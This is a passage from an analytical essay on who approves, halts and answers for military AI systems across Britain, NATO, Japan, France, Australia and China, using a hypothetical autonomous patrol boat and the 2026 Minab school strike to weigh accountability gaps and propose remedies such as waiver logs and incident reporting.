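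Governments insist on this because they answer to their own parliaments and courts for what their troops do, and because they are bound by different treaties. Britain and France have joined the 1977 protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules. Members keep similar control over data, and can restrict who else receives the secret information they give NATO.

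NATO can still set common standards. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. After NATO agrees on a technical standard, each country decides whether to adopt it and may attach reservations. Rules made by consensus tend to be broad, slow to arrive and unevenly applied, but a government has less excuse for ignoring a rule it has agreed to.

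NATO's defence ministers agreed in October 2022 to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, made up of experts from the member states. Its first task was to develop a certification standard that companies and public bodies could use to check whether an AI project follows NATO's principles and international law. NATO expected to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but JSP 936 still described it as under development in November 2024.

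Despite its name, the board does not review weapons for approval. If the British patrol boat failed to meet the standard, Britain could still field it. Allies could then refuse to connect the boat to their networks or sail beside it, which could matter a great deal to a navy that expects to fight in a coalition. The board's standards would have more force if members agreed in advance to require them of each other.

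NATO has more control over software it buys for itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. NATO officials can decide how those headquarters use the software, but they depend on member states for much of its data.

### The accelerator's test centres

NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps start-ups develop technology with military uses. As the sponsor, it chooses the companies, gives them grants that start at about €100,000 and offers them access to a network of around 200 test centres. The centres act as hosts, and most are existing universities, laboratories and military sites that national governments put forward.

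Suppose DIANA supports a start-up with an autonomous boat and arranges a trial in Portugal. DIANA controls the funding and the test centre controls the trial, but Portuguese authorities decide whether the boat may use certain radio frequencies, carry explosives or leave the harbour. Neither DIANA nor the other NATO members can overrule a refusal.

DIANA can take the trial elsewhere, though. Because there are many centres in different countries, it depends less on any one host than does an American sponsor whose weapon needs a particular range. But a company could look for the country with the loosest safety rules. DIANA could prevent this by setting minimum safety conditions for every trial it funds. Even a successful trial does not oblige any government to buy the boat.

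### Japan, France and Australia

Japan published a guideline for AI in defence equipment in June 2025. It classes research and development projects as high-risk if the AI's output affects the use of destructive force, and as low-risk if it doesn't. High-risk projects need a legal and policy review, followed by a technical review. The legal and policy review stops a project if the equipment could not comply with international or domestic law, or if it would be a fully autonomous lethal weapon with no human involvement. Teams on low-risk projects mainly do their own checks.

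The armed patrol boat would be high-risk, and its developers would have to show how people stay involved in its attacks. The control-room software would probably also count as high-risk, because its recommendations affect whether a helicopter fires. Japan reviews some systems earlier than the United States does, and rules out a category that Directive 3000.09 permits. But the guideline covers research and development, and does not specify who may use a finished system in a particular operation. It also does not appear to require the defence minister's signature.

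France has put more weight on advice. Its defence ethics committee, which started work in 2020, has 18 civilian and military members and advises the minister for the armed forces. In 2021 the committee published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, recommending that France renounce weapons that could change the scope of their own mission without human approval, but accept weapons with some autonomous functions if people remain in command of them. The government had already taken the first position, so it is hard to tell how much difference the committee made.

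The French opinion is much more useful to outsiders than the British minutes, because it gives a full argument and recommendations that readers can compare with later policy. But the French committee has no more formal power than the British panel. It considers general questions, and the minister can reject its answers.

Australia's general policy, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), covers every stage of a technology's life. In 2019, Australia told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that it relies on many layers of control, including legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement. This approach does not depend on one person's approval, but the people responsible for one layer may assume that those at another have caught a problem.

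### What is known about China

According to China's published documents, the Communist Party has absolute leadership over the armed forces, and the Central Military Commission commands them. The Party and the state formally have separate commissions, but in practice both have the same members. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs both. Under the state constitution, the chairman has overall responsibility for the commission's work, and the National Defence Law gives the commission authority over plans for developing weapons.

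Commanders in the field also share power with Party committees. The Party's published regulations on political work in the military leave major decisions to these committees. In an emergency, a unit's leaders may act first but must then report to the committee. A commander who shut down a faulty weapon could presumably rely on that rule, although it was not written for AI.

In 2022 China told a United Nations meeting that autonomous weapons are unacceptable if they have all of several characteristics, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. This category is narrow, because a lethal weapon with an off switch would fall outside it even if people rarely used the switch.

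China must review new weapons because it has joined the 1977 protocol, but it has published little about how it does this. Outsiders do not know which office would approve an autonomous patrol boat, whether Xi would have to sign, which experts would advise him or how often they have objected. The commission's broad legal authority does not settle these questions, because a small group of leaders cannot examine every weapon, and whoever prepares their papers may have considerable real authority.

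### The arrangements compared

| | Who approves the riskiest systems | Must a politician sign? | Are advisers' views public? | Who can stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The second permanent secretary | Only "by exception" | Yes, as summaries without names | The military chain of command; the ministry must withdraw a system that misbehaves |
| NATO | Each member for its own systems | Depends on the member | Some principles and summaries | The NATO commander within an operation; each member for its own forces |
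| Japan | The defence ministry, after legal and technical reviews | Not under the 2025 guideline, it appears | No regular publication | The reviewers during development; the military chain of command in operations |
| France | The armed forces ministry, with no separate public procedure for AI | No published rule for AI | Yes, in published opinions | The military chain of command |
| China | Unknown below the Central Military Commission | Unknown for individual systems | No | The commission; little is known about lower levels |

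None of these published rules automatically requires an elected politician to approve a dangerous AI system. The American review does not either, though two of its three reviewers at each stage are Senate-confirmed political appointees. Britain chose a permanent civil servant, who has the advantage of not having to worry about the next election but has less standing to refuse if the defence secretary wants the weapon.

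### A British boat, an Estonian port and Ukrainian data

In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs so it can train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, as Cole and Wilkinson describe. Suppose the Royal Navy uses Ukrainian recordings of explosive boats to train its own version of the patrol boat, then stations the boat in an Estonian port, where it joins a NATO operation in the Baltic.

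Before this happens, the Navy's senior AI officer must be satisfied that the Ukrainian data meets British policy. JSP 936 is stricter about AI and data that Britain receives than about what it shares. If Britain shared the finished software with Estonia, the officer "should" check "as far as possible" that Estonia would use it in line with British policy.

If the boat starts tracking an Estonian fishing vessel as an enemy, the British operator can stop the boat in seconds. Her commander can then keep it in port, and the ministry can withdraw every boat of that type. JSP 936 requires the ministry to withdraw them if the fault puts them outside acceptable bounds.

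The NATO commander can cancel the boat's patrols but cannot change its software or make Britain send it out again. Britain can stop the patrols even if the commander wants them to continue, because Britain keeps full command.

Estonia can close the port and its waters to the boat. It cannot switch the boat off at sea unless Britain has given it the means, and closing the port during a patrol could leave an armed boat with nowhere to go. Britain and Estonia should therefore agree beforehand on a place where the boat can wait with its gun disabled.

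Ukraine has the least power to halt anything that night. It can stop sending new recordings, but the boat will keep running a model trained on the old ones. Ukraine could demand that Britain retrain the model without its data only if their agreement allowed this, and retraining might take weeks. If the boat relied on a live Ukrainian feed instead, Ukraine could cut the feed at once, perhaps in the middle of an engagement.

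The American supplier may be a fifth party to these decisions, without anyone having planned for it. Britain depends heavily on American technology, and Cole and Wilkinson report worries in Westminster about a "kill switch". The supplier could interrupt a model running on its own servers, but normally not a copy on a closed British network.

Restarting the boat's NATO patrols takes more agreement than stopping them, because Britain, Estonia and the NATO commander must all be willing. If each is unwilling on 5% of nights, independently of the others, the boat will stay in port about one night in seven (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). That may be acceptable for the sake of protecting fishermen, but the people who plan the harbour's defence need to know about it.

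The first warning may also reach a country that doesn't control the boat. Fishermen would probably call the Estonian coastguard, while the operator who could stop the boat might see nothing unusual on her screen. The simplest remedy is to seat an Estonian liaison officer beside her, with the right to order a stop but not a restart.

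## Who answers when authority is divided

A liaison officer beside the operator will not prevent every mistake. If the British patrol boat sinks an Estonian fishing vessel, the Royal Navy might blame the software, the supplier might blame the Ukrainian recordings, and the operator might say that her screen showed an enemy. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. When many offices share the decisions, each has its own part to explain, but perhaps none has to bear consequences for the deaths.

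### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

A machine's maker or operator usually gets the blame for the harm it does, because they can predict and control what it does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this stops being fair when a machine learns, since it may act in ways that neither of them could foresee. The machine cannot take the blame either, which leaves a gap in responsibility. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued against blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the killing.

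Sparrow had in mind machines with far more freedom than the patrol boat. The boat's software stays the same between updates, so the Navy can test the exact version it sends to sea and foresee at least some of its errors.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands, and it arises even when no machine is involved.

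In practice, someone often gets the blame anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Hawley makes much the same complaint about the reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director.

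### Four ways of answering

An official can answer for a decision in at least four ways:

- Legal liability: a court convicts someone or orders compensation. American law bars most claims against the government over combat. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a supplier can also escape many lawsuits over a design the government approved, provided it warned the government of the dangers it knew about.
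- Command responsibility: a commander is criminally liable for her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or had reason to know of them and did not try to prevent or punish them. A software error is not a subordinate's crime, so this rule may not apply to it.
- Professional discipline: the armed forces reprimand, demote or dismiss someone who neglected a duty, even if no crime took place.
- Political accountability: the secretary answers to the president and Congress, and the president to voters. They may have to answer for failures they had no personal part in.

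An institution can accept responsibility without punishing anyone. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month (AP, 2026). But Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved a recommendation to punish nobody.

### Whether it is fair to blame anyone

The argument that divided authority leaves nobody to blame runs as follows:

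1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew enough about the danger and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When many offices share a decision, nobody has enough of both.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for harm that a shared decision causes.

Military tradition holds that commanders cannot delegate their responsibility. This rule ensures that somebody has to explain a failure, but it does not show that a commander deserves blame for a fault nobody could have told her about. The rule also works only within one chain of command. The head of Central Command, for example, never had the power to approve the patrol boat's software, so she could not have delegated it.

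Another answer is to hold the organisation liable. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. The Navy's files may together contain every fact needed to prevent an accident, even though no officer has read them all. If the organisation is liable, the victims' families can be compensated without anyone first identifying a culprit. But taxpayers provide the money, so the officials involved have little reason to act differently next time.

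The most convincing reply is that people can answer for their own part. An official who signs a waiver does not control the boat, but she can refuse to sign until she has seen the evidence. Thompson's own solution is similar. He would judge each official by what he or she contributed, and ask whether ignorance or compulsion is a good excuse, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone collectively. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the official could have asked.

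The second premise is therefore too sweeping. Sometimes people will die even though every official made a reasonable decision on the information available. But nobody can know this has happened without finding out what each official knew.

### A sinking under a waiver

Suppose the three senior reviewers have approved the US Navy's patrol boat, and it guards its harbour in the Middle East.

1. An enemy starts attacking ships with jet skis full of explosives. The company trains a new targeting model that recognises them.
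2. In 1,000 realistic trials, the new model wrongly attacks a harmless vessel five times. All five errors come from the 50 trials at dusk, so its error rate is 10% at dusk. The company puts this figure in an appendix.
3. The Navy's programme manager writes a one-page summary that gives only the overall error rate, 0.5%.
4. The update is a big enough change to need two new senior reviews. The under secretary for acquisition requests a waiver, and the deputy secretary grants one for 60 days.
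5. Central Command sends the boat out every evening at dusk. On the sixth evening it sinks a fishing vessel and kills five people. The operator, who was supervising four boats, had nine seconds to stop it.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have stopped | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Every error happened at dusk | Delivery of the update | Why the warning was in an appendix |
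| The programme manager | The same, if he read the appendix | The request for a waiver, or patrols at dusk under it | Why the summary omitted the dusk figure |
| The under secretary for acquisition | The overall error rate | The request for a waiver | Whether she asked how the rate varied |
| The deputy secretary | The overall error rate and the enemy threat | The fielding of the update | Why the need was urgent enough, and why he set no limits |
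| The head of Central Command | The boat had clearance, and fishermen go out at dusk | The evening patrols | Whether her staff asked what had changed |
| The operator | Her screen showed a hostile craft | The attack, for nine seconds | What she saw and did |

If the boat passes close to four fishing vessels each evening, the chance that it wrongly attacks at least one that evening is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Anyone who had read the appendix could have foreseen a sinking within days. The programme manager had enough knowledge and control to act on the risk, since he had this information and could simply have asked for a waiver that allowed patrols only in daylight.

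The deputy secretary saw a better figure, but it should have worried him too. Over 60 evenings the boat would pass 240 fishing vessels, and even an error rate of 0.5% per vessel gives a 70% chance of at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.995²⁴⁰). He may have thought the risk was worth taking while jet skis were sinking ships. If so, he should be able to show that he considered it.

The operator knew the least and had the least time, yet she is the easiest to blame because a log shows to the second that she did not press the stop button. The programme manager's omission is much harder to find, but he cannot claim that the waiver excused him from testing, because it covers only the senior review. The company might escape a lawsuit because it disclosed the danger, although a court could ask whether disclosing it in an appendix was enough warning.

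An investigator would need these records:

- the boat's radar and camera recordings, so that engineers can run the old and new models on them and see whether the update made the difference;
- a log of what the operator's screen displayed and which controls she used;
- the result of every trial, with the time of day and the weather;
- the waiver request, its attachments and the signed decision, which show what the deputy secretary had in front of him;
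- messages that show who received the appendix;
- the patrol orders and the watch roster, which show that one person was supervising four boats;
- reports of earlier near misses.

Several of these will exist only if someone has arranged to keep them. For instance, the boat might record over its video every 48 hours, or sink with the only copy.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to AP. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed that builders added separate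 entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial US military inquiry found American forces were probably responsible. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion in September. But President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," and the Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility.

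#### The target data

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a press report that Central Command's officers worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building had become a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The analyst's note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems were not connected. A US official gave AP a similar account and said the people who prepared targets did not know the building was a school.

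A more serious allegation is that commanders had a warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These accounts are consistent with one another, but some may come from the same people, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would let outsiders check them.

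The UN mission went further than the leaks and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. They had relied on intelligence that placed a senior Iranian commander there, without sufficiently verifying it. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the forces struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission called this reckless and a war crime.

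The UN fact-finding mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, while the mission found no evidence that the school itself was used for military purposes. Both statements could be true, but a neighboring base does not make a school a lawful target.

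#### The role of AI

American forces used AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven Smart System helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that either system proposed the school as a target.

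Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed humans rather than AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what part Claude had played, because the company could not see how the military used its models. He believed the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision", according to The Next Web (2026).

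That principle offers little protection when the human and the software rely on the same outdated file. A record that labels a school as a naval building will mislead both. AI may still have contributed indirectly, if a faster supply of targets left people less time to check each one. It is not known whether that happened in Minab. An investigator would have to compare how long officers spent on the target with how long they normally spent before Maven.

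#### Who has answered for it

The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the general would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But the general had reportedly submitted findings in April, and Central Command still held them in July.

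Officials disagree about the reason for the delay. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* cites sources who told CNN that leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the intelligence review, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

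In October Senator Kirsten Gillibrand criticised a reported plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not confirmed the plan, and the findings were still secret in mid-October, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). No public report appears to name anyone the military has disciplined.

Minab looks like a problem of many hands, since the analyst who knew about the school did not approve the strike, and the people who approved it apparently did not know about the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew their information was old and could have ordered a new check, so they would have to answer for ignoring the warning even if nobody told them about the school. If the sources are wrong, the blame may lie mainly with whoever left the databases unconnected for years. Establishing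 which account is correct would require the unpublished findings or the records behind them.

### The bodies that check decisions

Central Command conducted the war, commissioned the investigation and then took charge of its findings. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it implemented the decision and controlled much of the monitoring. Four other bodies could check it more independently, but each has limits.

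The Pentagon's operational testing office can find a weapon's faults before they kill anyone. In 2025 Hegseth cut its staff to 45 people, 15 of them military, saying the office had redundant functions. It has since monitored few of the fast-track programmes. The services still have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

The inspector general can investigate almost anything in the Pentagon. The office's audit of Advana found that data-sharing agreements were missing, which can make it hard to trace who supplied a bad record. But the inspector general cannot impose recommendations, so the CDAO's office could reject most of those in the audit. The secretary can also stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence if he finds this necessary for national security, though the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.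 The job is also less secure than it was. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so Hegseth cannot dismiss its head. Its 2026 work on military AI is the most useful public evidence about ordinary projects. For an investigator, its most worrying survey finding is that respondents from three projects were unsure whether anyone would keep monitoring their system's output, because without monitoring the first errors may go unrecorded. But the auditors mostly study programmes, and a report on staffing will not show who approved a particular strike.

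Congress has the most power but has used little of it over Minab. In July Gillibrand and 24 other senators, all from the minority party, demanded an unclassified account, but they could not issue a subpoena on their own. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also said that Congress had not received enough information. Congress has more leverage when it withholds money than when it sends letters. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. It could also withhold money until it receives the Minab findings.

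Independence also depends on what happens to people who report bad news. Cohen's sources linked the missing intelligence review to an earlier dispute, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, another analyst might hesitate to volunteer a similar review.

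### Remedies

Giving every system a named owner is easy and shows investigators whom to ask first. It would have helped most with the target database, where one officer could have been responsible for checking the Minab entry every year. But an owner who lacks the staff or authority to fix a problem can only take the blame for it. A former official told AP that cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection office had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike.

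A log of waivers would do more, because it records what an official knew at the time. Each entry should give the signer's name, the reason, the evidence, any limits and an end date. For the patrol boat, a form that had to include the error rate at night, at dusk and in bad weather would probably have exposed the problem before the deputy secretary signed. Congress already receives notices of waivers under Directive 3000.09, but it isn't guaranteed notice of waivers from the Barrier Removal Board.

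The same log should cover software warnings that people override. Suppose 200 of 1,000 targets carry an alert about old intelligence, and an officer needs two minutes to enter a name and a reason for ignoring each alert. That would take less than seven hours in total, which a large headquarters can spare even on the first day of a war. Some officers would enter "urgent" as the reason every time, but the log would show that to investigators, and to a commander the same evening.

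Officials should also have to explain why they reject a specific warning from testers or lawyers. This requirement works only if warnings are fairly rare. If every file contains forty warnings, and most protect the writer more than the fishermen, the deputy secretary will sign a standard reply. Testers should therefore have to rank their concerns and put the most serious one on the first page.

Incident reports are the most valuable of these remedies because they can prevent accidents as well as explain them. The Senate committee's draft register would include near misses, such as an evening when the boat aimed at a fishing vessel and the operator stopped it in time. People will report their own near misses only if it is safe to do so. American pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty for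 an unintentional violation.

The armed services already run separate safety and legal investigations after aircraft accidents. Safety investigators take statements that the services cannot use for discipline, and legal investigators collect their own evidence about fault. Strikes that go wrong need the same arrangement. If CNN's sources are right, commanders who were still bombing Iran could not read what the Minab interviews had revealed. With a separate safety inquiry, investigators could have told them within days to recheck every target whose intelligence was old, before anyone decided who was to blame.

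None of these records helps the public if the command that made the mistake can withhold them indefinitely. Congress could require an unclassified summary within 180 days of any strike that appears to have killed many civilians, and let the secretary delay it only if he gives the defence committees his reasons in writing. Under that rule, the summary of the Minab strike would have been due on 27 August.
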